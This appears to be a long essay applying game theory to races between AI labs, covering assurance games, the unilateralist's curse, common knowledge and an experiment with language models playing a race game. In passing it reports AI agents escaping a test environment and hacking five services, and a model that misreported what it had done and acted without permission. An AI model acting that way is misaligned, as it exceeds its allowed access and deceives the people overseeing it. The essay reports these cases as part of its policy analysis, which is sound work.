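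Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent.

Each model's play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted every player's opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people's play appeared in all eleven. About 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three mostly safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

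The models also differed in how they responded to their rivals. In a statistical model that predicted each player's next choice, the opponent's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the companies carried the most weight. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe under the lowest risk cap and almost never did under the highest. Its copies therefore nearly always made the same choice as each other, so the game provides little evidence of how it would treat a rival that behaved differently.

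Describing a company's executive in the instructions as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding rivals had no consistent effect in the two models that Pham and colleagues tested. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. The payoffs changed along with the number of players, so these results don't refute the theoretical finding that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

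It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better. But a model that chooses Unsafe could be reacting to the wording of the prompt rather than to its rival, so these results are a poor guide to what companies would do.

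### Shorter testing at OpenAI

The best-known report of a lab cutting its safety testing dates from April 2025. The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given evaluators just days to test its models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 model had days (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The insiders said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the approach "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

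These articles all retell the Financial Times story, so they count as one source. Eight insiders is a respectable number, but they are anonymous, and their account of OpenAI's motive is partly interpretation. Better tools for evaluators might also explain why testing took less time, but not why people complained of less thorough tests and fewer resources. The story is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI cut its testing, and weaker evidence that its rivals were the reason.

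In 2026 the testimony became more public but less specific. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters in July that he had talked with White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development. It also reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition in which lab employees described the pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

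Statements like these show that people inside the labs feel unable to slow down alone. This is relevant to the third premise, which is about what labs believe about one another. But the statements don't identify a test that a lab skipped or a release that it rushed. They are also convenient for the companies, which can use pressure from competitors to excuse their conduct as well as explain it.

### A lab that slowed down first

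OpenAI also provides the clearest cases of restraint. In July 2026, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

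OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The large training run resumed on August 28, ten days after that announcement, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

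A month later OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, quotes the company's head of safety systems by name on the reasons. The model was less truthful with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This account is better sourced than the 2025 story about testing. A company has an obvious motive to advertise its caution, but cancelling a nearly finished product is expensive, which makes publicity a less likely explanation.

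So a lab will sometimes slow down despite commercial pressure, without waiting for its rivals. This still fits the game theory fairly well, since an accident or a bad test result lowers a lab's expected payoff from racing. With GPT-6.1 Astra, safety and commercial interests may also have favored the same decision, since customers have little use for an assistant that misreports its work.

The summer's events don't settle whether one lab's restraint leads others to slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict. The pauses were too short, and the hack gave every other lab its own reason to be careful.

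### The race to the top

In Dario Amodei's "race to the top" theory, a lab adopts a responsible practice that helps it attract staff, customers or favorable publicity, and its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing out. They can also adopt safety techniques that the lab publishes.

Amodei's most detailed example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few people have done this, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says the effect is stronger when the careful lab is also the leading one, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

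The mechanism makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where a lone racer gets 12 and its careful rival gets 0. Suppose the careful lab wins over recruits and customers worth 3 points from the racer. The racer now gets 9, less than the 10 from mutual care, so if both labs are careful, neither gains by racing. But the careful lab gets only 3, less than the 4 from mutual racing, so a lab that expects its rival to race will still race. The shift must be worth more than 4 points for care to be the best choice whatever the rival does. A good reputation could therefore solve the problem by itself, but only if it is worth a lot compared with the market a careful lab stands to lose.

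Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them. He also has an interest in the theory, which is part of his case for Anthropic's existence. The public cases that might support it are hard to interpret:

- **Outside evaluators.** In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The White House Accord of the same month advocated similar steps. This could be an example spreading, but the government was involved, and Amodei had called on governments to require the practice of other companies.
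- **Restricted releases.** In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. In September OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking features, as reported by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. But the US government had already asked both companies to restrict earlier models, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had also just had its own hacking incident.

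*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, partly out of concern about what would happen if one developer paused alone. This case counts against the theory, because a reputation for safety was evidently not enough to make the promise worth keeping.

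The race to the top is most plausible for practices that demand fairly little of a company and are easy for outsiders to see. Slowing down demands a lot, and rivals gain from it immediately. Amodei seems to accept this distinction, because Anthropic adopted the evaluators on its own, while he argued that limits on the pace of AI need coordination across the industry.

### How far the first premise holds

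The race experiment can't test the first premise, that competition rewards speed over safety, because Fernández Domingos and Han built that reward into the rules. An Unsafe choice always paid 1.4 units more that round and moved the company further. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one. It is more useful for the third premise, because it suggests that people become more reckless when they see a rival being reckless.

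A narrower version of the premise is easier to believe for real labs, namely that competition rewards speed over precautions that take time or money and are hard for outsiders to see. For example, few customers or recruits would know if a lab had tested its model for days instead of months, but everyone can see which lab released its model first. Competition may do much less harm to visible precautions, and may even encourage some of them.

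A direct test would record, for many releases from several labs, how long each lab tested its model and whether a rival had just released one or was about to. If labs consistently tested for less time around a rival's release, even for models of similar capability, that would be much stronger evidence than one newspaper's account of one company.

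## Why trusting each developer is not enough

In the argument for a shared rule, a trusted developer is one whose payoffs are those of the assurance game, so it would be careful if it were sure that the others would be. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of trust, which can mean believing that a company is honest, competent or well-meaning. A trusted developer will still race whenever it is not sure enough of its rivals, and they may be in the same position.

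### How sure a lab has to be

Let c be a lab's payoff from mutual care, s its payoff from being careful alone, t its payoff from racing alone and d its payoff from mutual racing. (Askell and colleagues use other letters for the same four numbers.) As before, p is the probability that a lab puts on its rival being careful. Its expected payoffs from care and from racing are equal when

p(c − t) = (1 − p)(d − s),

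which gives a threshold of

p = (d − s) / ((c − t) + (d − s)).

Above this value, care is the better choice. The formula compares the losses from two mistakes. A lab that races against a rival that would have been careful loses c − t, and a lab that is careful against a racer loses d − s. In the assurance table these losses are 2 and 4, so the threshold is again two-thirds. If the second loss doubled to 8, a lab would have to be 80 percent sure that its rival would be careful.

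Now suppose there are five labs. A careful lab gets 10 if all four others are careful and 0 if any of them races. A racing lab gets 8 if all four others are careful and 4 otherwise. The threshold for being careful is still two-thirds, but it now applies to the chance that all four rivals are careful. If a lab is 90 percent sure that each rival will be careful, and treats their choices as independent, it is only 65.6 percent sure that all four will be (0.9⁴ = 0.656). That is just under two-thirds, so it races. The other four labs reason the same way, so all five race even though each was 90 percent sure that any given rival would be careful.

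| Number of labs | Chance that all rivals are careful, at 90 percent each | Confidence needed in each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 67% |
| 3 | 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 73% | 87% |
| 5 | 66% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 39% | 96% |

The five-lab case is very close to the threshold, so changing its assumptions can change the result. If the labs tend to be careful or careless together, perhaps because they all see the same evidence of danger, the chance that all four rivals are careful could be as high as 90 percent. If the careful labs can tolerate one racer, such as a small company far behind the front, each needs only three of its four rivals to be careful, and the chance of at least that many is 95 percent. The result therefore depends on how many labs could each upset the arrangement alone, which may be fewer than the total number of labs.

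The 90 percent above was a lab's confidence that a rival will be careful. The problem is worse if the lab is only 90 percent sure that each rival is trustworthy, because it then also has to predict what a trustworthy rival will do, and that rival has to make the same prediction about everyone else.

### How small doubts spread

A man takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether two rational people could reason themselves into a fight like this, with each round of "he thinks I think" adding to their motive to attack. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) notes that business partners have the same problem when they suspect each other of planning to run off with the joint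 assets.

Schelling first concluded that fear of the other side's fear added nothing as long as each side's probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality, error or a hidden preference for war, stayed below a limit. He gave each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attacked. Neither side chose to attack when that probability was 20 percent on both sides, but both attacked at once when it was 80 percent on one side and 20 percent on the other. The limit was 50 percent, which is also what the formula above gives for his payoffs. In the labs' assurance game, the equivalent limit is a one-in-three chance that the rival races regardless.

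This reassuring result rests on the strong assumption that both sides' probabilities are "known and known to be known". Schelling also found that a gradual spiral could appear once he stopped treating each side as a single calm decision-maker. A nervous person becomes more likely to shoot as they become more frightened, which frightens the other person. Warning systems can create the same kind of spiral. A government that fears a surprise attack will set its system to react to weaker evidence. This causes more false alarms and puts its opponent in greater danger, so the opponent does the same. A lab could react similarly to rumours of a rival's secret training run. The more it fears being left behind, the weaker the rumour it will act on, and its rivals will see it speeding up without knowing why.

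*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that decide at the same moment whether to arm. Nearly every type of government would prefer that neither side armed, but a few types would arm whatever the other side did, and neither government knows which type it is facing. A slight chance of facing one of these few can be enough to set off a spiral in which every type arms, even without panic or false alarms.

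The following numbers show how this could happen to two labs. Mutual care is worth 0 to each. A careful lab whose rival races loses 20 points. Racing costs a lab between 0 and 10 points in money, reputation and troubled consciences, with every value equally likely, and each lab knows only its own cost. Racing against a careful rival also brings a bonus of 0.1 points. Only a lab with a cost below 0.1 would race against a rival it knew to be careful, and just 1 percent of possible labs are like that. Then:

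1. Each lab sees at least a 1 percent chance that its rival will race. That makes care worth −0.2 on average, so a lab will race if its cost is below about 0.3 (the 0.2 it avoids losing plus most of the 0.1 bonus). About 3 percent of labs have costs that low.
2. Every lab can work this out, so the chance that a rival races is now at least 3 percent. This is enough to make labs with costs up to about 0.7 race, or 7 percent of them.
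3. The same reasoning takes the figure to 15 percent, then 31, then 62, and then to everyone.

There is a 98 percent chance that both labs are trusted ones, and they race with certainty.

The difference from Schelling's first model is that these labs vary by degrees. Each round of doubt finds a few more labs that were only slightly more reluctant than the last ones to give in. Baliga and Sjöström's proof needs several conditions:

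- Even the most reluctant lab would race if it were sure that its rival would. (The highest cost, 10, is less than the loss of 20.)
- Each side's cost is private, and one side's cost reveals nothing about the other's.
- Costs vary enough. For every cost x, the share of labs with a cost of x or less must be at least x divided by the loss from being left behind. In the example, half of all labs have costs of 5 or less, and the condition requires only 5/20, or a quarter.
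- The two sides choose without talking first.

The result is most fragile in the third condition, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Suppose 1 percent of labs have costs below 0.1 and the rest have costs between 5 and 10. The spiral stops at the first step because no labs have costs near 0.3, where the first doubt would be enough to make them race. Mutual care can then survive among the 99 percent, although universal racing is also an equilibrium. The spiral also can't start if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

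The spiral also requires that racing provoke more racing, which isn't true of every conflict. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), which presents a later bargaining model, found that aggression encourages aggression if conflict does the parties little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and otherwise discourages it. Moving first plausibly does bring a large advantage in the AI industry. It is much harder to judge from outside whether labs' reluctance to race varies gradually or divides them into two distinct groups, so I would not put a probability on the spiral. The model is useful for showing that a high chance of good intentions on both sides guarantees very little.

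### Honest labs that disagree about the danger

A lab's payoffs depend on its own estimate of the danger, and honest people can estimate it very differently. The first section described a lab that would get 12 points from racing alone but prefers mutual care, worth 10, because it sees a one in three chance of a disaster that would leave it with nothing. A second lab with the same values might put that chance at one in ten. It would then expect 10.8 points from racing alone, and would race even against a rival it knew to be careful. Any lab with these values would do the same if it put the chance below one in six. Knowing that a rival's leaders are decent people is therefore not enough to know whether they would race against a careful lab.

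When several labs each decide for themselves, the most optimistic one matters most. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. If each member acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step too often, even if all of them care only about the common good. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who in 1859 released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, something many other people could have done but hadn't.

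Their model can be applied to five labs, each able to release an AI system that would do harm, with a value of −1. Each lab's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one lab has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do good, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 58 percent. If the labs instead took a majority vote and kept to it, the chance of a harmful release would be about 3 percent.

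The argument is less clear-cut for racing than for a single release, because one fast lab doesn't decide the outcome alone. But if the others speed up to match it, the least worried lab sets the pace for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues also show that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because any member can then block it. A voluntary slowdown that works only if every lab joins has this weakness, and the least worried lab is again the most likely to refuse.

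The heads of real labs disagree about timing. In a World Economic Forum conversation at Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of five to ten years. Both said they would welcome more time. These are not estimates of danger, but a lab that expects to have ten years has less reason to hold back this year than one that expects to have two.

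Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group share their evidence, discount their own optimism, or defer to a vote or an existing law. Their slogan for the last approach is "comply in action, defy in thought". A lab could obey a rule that it still believed was too strict.

One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the prevailing view. Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to others with access to them. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm, and that the curse could be real even if defiance has been good for humanity on balance. The objection seems weakest where a mistake would be irreversible, which is the kind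 of mistake that worries the labs.

### Each lab's faith in its own lead

A lab can also race for unselfish reasons. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives people of its benefits. He was writing about governments, but a lab could think the same way about a careless competitor.

Suppose a lab in the assurance game believes the world would be slightly safer if it were in front, so it values racing alone at 9 instead of 8 and being left behind at −1 instead of 0. To choose care, it must now be five-sixths confident that its rival will too, up from two-thirds. If the belief is strong enough to raise the value of racing alone from 8 to 11, racing alone is worth more than mutual care, and the lab is in a prisoner's dilemma. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would count as enmity, although the lab bears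 its rival no ill will.

Two labs can each believe that their own lead would be safer than the other's, but they can't both be right. Each sees its own precautions in detail and its rival's only from a distance, so either could easily overrate its own safety by comparison.

The belief also assumes that careful people can make powerful AI safe. Amodei argued in November that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Mowshowitz's doubts are justified, being in front makes a careful lab less safe than it thinks, and the lab has less reason to race.

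If a rule slowed every lab equally, none would have to give up this belief, since the leader could stay in front. Amodei similarly said that a speed limit agreed between countries "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" (quoted in ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

### Leaders, investors and circumstances change

Trust in a lab is often trust in the person who runs it. Baliga and Sjöström mention that a country's demand for weapons may be specific to "a certain leader", and leaders get replaced. Leaders also don't decide everything while in office. Schelling observed that even a government with cool-headed leaders is an imperfect decision system, because its decisions in a crisis may depend on who is in the room and which studies are finished. The same is surely true of a company with a board, investors and several rival teams.

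Small yearly risks add up quickly. Suppose five labs fully trust one another today, but each has a 5 percent chance per year of a change that turns it into a determined racer. After two years, the chance that a given lab's four rivals are all unchanged is 66 percent, already below the two-thirds needed in the five-lab example. The 5 percent figure is invented, but it doesn't seem high for an industry this young.

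Money is the most visible source of such changes. In September 2026, ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings. New shareholders may not share the founders' concerns, and a listing gives the founders more to lose from a delay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against relying on Amodei even if his concern is genuine. In his summary of the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he says that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing.

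The listing is a fair point, but "cannot be" is too strong. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, and it had earlier paused training at considerable cost. Karpf in effect assumes that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument for a shared rule does not need that assumption, because a leader whose interests and principles agree today may face different investors or a different market in two years.

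A lab can also change course under the same leader. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic has gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone is worthwhile. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei has called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

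### Whether a few leaders could manage without a law

The leaders of the main labs know each other, and several of them say they want the same thing. At Davos, Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". He also said that governments would need to play a role, so he was not arguing against legislation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

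Game theory supports this view more than its critics usually admit. Schelling thought that if the householder and the burglar could talk, and each could plainly see how likely the other was to shoot anyway, they could reach an informal agreement that neither had a reason to break. Baliga and Sjöström found that exchanging messages, even with no penalty for lying, could cut the probability of an arms race from 100 percent to almost zero, as long as governments that would arm regardless were rare enough. In the five-lab example, a conversation that raised each lab's confidence in each rival from 90 to 91 percent would make care worthwhile.

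Voluntary restraint also has a precedent. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. But it lasted only months, and the microbiologists faced no financial pressure from an upcoming sale of shares in their laboratories.

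Conciliatory statements can also come from those who intend to compete. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the governments most determined to arm send the same conciliatory message as the most peaceful ones, because they want the other side to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's without intending to comply. They think the 1963 test ban treaty, by contrast, may have been sincere on both sides. A lab that planned to race would have had good reason to join the endorsements of September 12, so the endorsements from all four labs are weak evidence of what any one of them intends.

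Even sincere talks between developers mainly remove doubts about motives. They may narrow an honest disagreement about the danger, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that such disagreements often persist after full discussion. A promise between two chief executives also does not bind their successors.

A law applies to a company whoever runs it, but the labs have to trust an institution instead. Institutions can also fail. A government may enforce a rule badly, repeal it or never pass it, and ABC News listed opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown. But the labs would not need to trust the regulator very much. Suppose one of the five labs thinks there is an even chance that a regulator will keep all its rivals careful, and that otherwise they will behave as they would have without one. Its confidence that all four will be careful rises from 66 to 83 percent, above the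 two-thirds it needs. To be that confident without a regulator, it would have to be more than 95 percent sure of each rival separately.

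## Common knowledge and what a public rule adds to private assurances

In the assurance game, a lab has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful before it will be careful itself. The rival's choice depends on its own confidence, so each lab also has to judge what the other believes. The effect of reassuring news therefore depends on how it reaches the labs, as well as on whether it is true.

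Suppose labs A and B have each quietly decided to hold back. A journalist finds out and tells each lab, in confidence, about both decisions. But A doesn't know that the journalist has also told B. For all A knows, B still expects A to race and will drop its own plan for that reason. If A thinks the chance of this is more than one in three, it races. B is in the same position, so both labs may race even though each knew that the other planned to hold back.

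The journalist could go back and tell each lab that the other has heard the news. That would remove this doubt, but neither lab would know that the other had been visited again.

### Levels of knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. The journalist's first visits achieved only this first level. At the second level, everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and at the third, everyone knows that too. The fact is common knowledge if all of the infinitely many levels hold.

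Nobody can hold an endless list of beliefs in their head. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, avoided the problem by asking what people have reason to believe instead of what they are actually thinking. In the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Lewis starts from a "basis", such as a public announcement, that meets three conditions:

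1. Everyone has reason to believe that the announcement took place.
2. Anyone who has reason to believe this also has reason to believe that everyone else does.
3. The announcement gives everyone reason to believe the fact in question.

If people also know that they share the same standards of reasoning, all the higher levels follow. The economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in 1976. In plain words, a fact is common knowledge if it follows from an event that cannot happen without everyone knowing it has happened.

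An announcement can change what people do even if they all knew its content already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a barbecue. Two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which both diners already know, and then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy people wipe their faces. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then realises that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face and wiped their own at the first ring. At the second ring, both wipe their faces, which they might never have done without the announcement.

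*Pacing the Frontier*, the petition by lab employees, may have had a similar effect. Many of the signatories presumably knew already that people at other labs shared their worries, and now they also know that those people know the worries are shared. But the petition made public only what its signatories want, and a lab needs to know how its rivals will act.

### Why a hundred private confirmations can fail

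Game theorists usually introduce the problem with two divisions of an army. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) also uses this example. The divisions will win if they attack together, but the enemy will rout either one that attacks alone. In the usual telling, the generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture on the way.

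No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one, and take the version that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must therefore attack even if it doesn't arrive, because otherwise the sender would sometimes attack alone. But then the last message is unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest messages.

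This proof requires a guarantee, but real decision-makers accept some risk. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that the problem can remain even when they do. The labs' payoffs can illustrate his result.

Say there is an even chance that the newest AI systems are dangerous. If they aren't, a lone racer gets 12 and the labs are in the prisoner's dilemma. If they are, the danger lowers that payoff to 8 and the labs are in the assurance game. Only lab A runs the test that can tell. If it finds danger, its computer automatically e-mails lab B, B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of going missing, which ends the exchange. Each lab can see how many messages its own computer has sent. Then:

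1. If A finds no danger, it races, because racing is its dominant strategy.
2. If B hears nothing, it is 99 percent sure that there was no danger and that A is racing. B races.
3. Suppose A finds danger, sends its message and gets no reply. Either its message went missing or B's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely (50.25 percent), because B could send a confirmation only if the message arrived. If the message went missing, B is racing. A can therefore be at most 49.75 percent sure that B will be careful, and it needs 67 percent. A races.
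4. Suppose B gets the first message, confirms it and hears no more. Either its confirmation went missing, in which case A is racing as in step 3, or A's next message did. B is again at most 49.75 percent sure of A, and races.
5. The same reasoning applies to every later message.

On average, 99 messages get through before one is lost. By then each lab knows about the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, yet both still race. If the danger had been common knowledge, mutual care would have been an equilibrium. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* starts with similar odds, 51 to 49, and proceeds the same way.

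The argument works only if the threshold is above one-half. If a lab needed to be only 40 percent sure that its rival would hold back, step 3 would fail, and A could hold back as soon as it had sent its first message.

### How much less than common knowledge is enough

Two real companies seem unlikely to race after exchanging 99 confirmations. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, agrees that coordinating would sometimes be rational where the models rule it out. He attributes the models' error to the assumption that the players have common knowledge of their own rationality.

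The chain of reasoning in the e-mail example breaks if a large enough minority of labs don't follow it. Suppose that 40 percent of labs don't follow the five steps and are careful as soon as they know about the danger, and that everyone knows this figure. If B has received only the first message and expects every lab to hold back after a confirmation, it can be about 70 percent sure that A will be careful. That is above the two-thirds threshold, so B holds back, and so does A once it has B's confirmation.

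Monderer and Samet (1989) give a more general reply in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replacing common knowledge with common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone is at least p sure of it, at least p sure that everyone else is too, and so on without end. Equivalently, a nearly public event has happened such that, whenever it happens, everyone is at least p sure that it has happened and at least p sure of the fact.

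In the labs' assurance game, p has to be above two-thirds. The e-mail exchange never reaches that level, because a lab waiting for a reply is less than half sure that its last message got through, however many messages have already arrived.

Suppose instead that a regulator discovers the danger and e-mails each lab separately, again with a 1 percent chance of losing each message, and no one confirms receipt. A lab that gets the warning is 99 percent sure that the other has it too, so whenever both receive it, the danger is common 99-percent belief. Both labs can then be careful, which 99 messages between them could not achieve. This works as long as the chance of losing a message is below one in three.

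*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* makes this point in general terms. In its model, a mediator informs both sides in the same way, and coordination succeeds if messages fail rarely enough. How rarely depends on the payoffs. The paper concludes that the method of communication matters more than the number of levels of knowledge. In the e-mail game, one lab always knows slightly more than the other, which is enough to start the chain of doubt.

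With five labs, each needs to be two-thirds sure that all four others will be careful. If each lab receives the regulator's message with 99 percent probability, a lab that has received it is 96 percent sure that all the others have too. A series of private conversations gives much weaker assurance. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result also holds for more than two players who meet openly in groups, as long as they never all meet at once. If labs A, B and C had dinner, and then C, D and E did, A would still be unsure what D had heard about the first dinner.

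A single call with all five chief executives would avoid that problem. So keeping assurances private doesn't necessarily make them fail, and a law isn't the only way to inform everyone at once.

Labs that need to be only two-thirds sure don't need true common knowledge, because a small chance that somebody missed the news does no harm. The forum post *Contra Common Knowledge* argues that true common knowledge never occurs in the real world, partly because many readers miss even a prominent post, and that may well be right.

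### Why racing can win even when care pays more

Common p-belief makes mutual care possible in the assurance game, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium too. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant, meaning the safer of the two, if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. A lab with that belief expects 5 points from care (half of 10) and 6 from racing (the average of 8 and 4). Racing is therefore risk-dominant, although mutual care gives each lab 10 points and mutual racing gives 4. In a two-player game like this one, racing is risk-dominant exactly when the threshold for care is above one-half.

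Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that slight uncertainty about payoffs can force players into the risk-dominant outcome. In a "global game", chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. As the errors shrink towards zero, only the risk-dominant choice remains.

To see how this could happen to the labs, let D be the number of points a lab loses to the danger when it races. A lone racer gets 12 − D, and two racers get 8 − D each. As before, a careful lab gets 10 if its rival is also careful and 0 if its rival races. Setting D to 4 gives the assurance table. Whatever its rival does, a lab should race if D is below 2 and be careful if D is above 8. Now suppose each lab measures D almost perfectly but doesn't see the other's measurement.

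A lab that measures D at just over 2 thinks there is a roughly even chance that its rival has measured D below 2 and is certain to race. Care then yields at most 5 points on average and racing about 8, so this lab races too. That makes racing the better choice for a lab with a slightly higher measurement, and so on up to D = 5, where racing no longer yields more than care against a rival equally likely to do either. The same reasoning runs down from 8, where labs are sure to be careful, and also stops at 5. At D = 4, both labs therefore race and get 4 points each, although each knows almost exactly how dangerous racing is and how much better mutual care would be.

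This resembles the spiral in Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model, except that the labs doubt each other's measurements instead of each other's motives. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describe a large applied literature that grew from the idea, beginning with work on speculative currency attacks.

The result depends on the measurements being private. If a regulator measured D and published the figure, the labs would all have the same number and know that they shared it. The chain of reasoning could not start, and both equilibria would be possible again. A penalty of slightly more than 1 point on every racer would do more, because it would have the same effect as raising D from 4 to just over 5, which would make care risk-dominant.

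Some experimental evidence also supports risk dominance. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) reports an experiment in which students in Barcelona played stag hunts for small sums of money, with a new randomly chosen partner each round. In one version, as in the labs' table, cooperating was the better choice only for a player who was at least two-thirds sure that the other would cooperate. Without communication, players in that version cooperated 40 percent of the time, and both players cooperated in only 21 percent of pairings. Across all three versions, cooperation fell over the ten rounds from 55–60 percent to 35–40 percent.

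Charness read the instructions aloud, so the payoffs were common knowledge from the start, but the players still had no reason to expect a particular choice from each other. Labs that all publicly agreed they were in an assurance game would have the same problem.

### What a promise is worth

Labs could try to reassure each other by promising to be careful. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann argued that such promises may convey nothing. His argument applies if each player wants the other to cooperate, regardless of what that player plans to do. Each player will then promise to cooperate whether or not it intends to, so the promise doesn't reveal its intentions.

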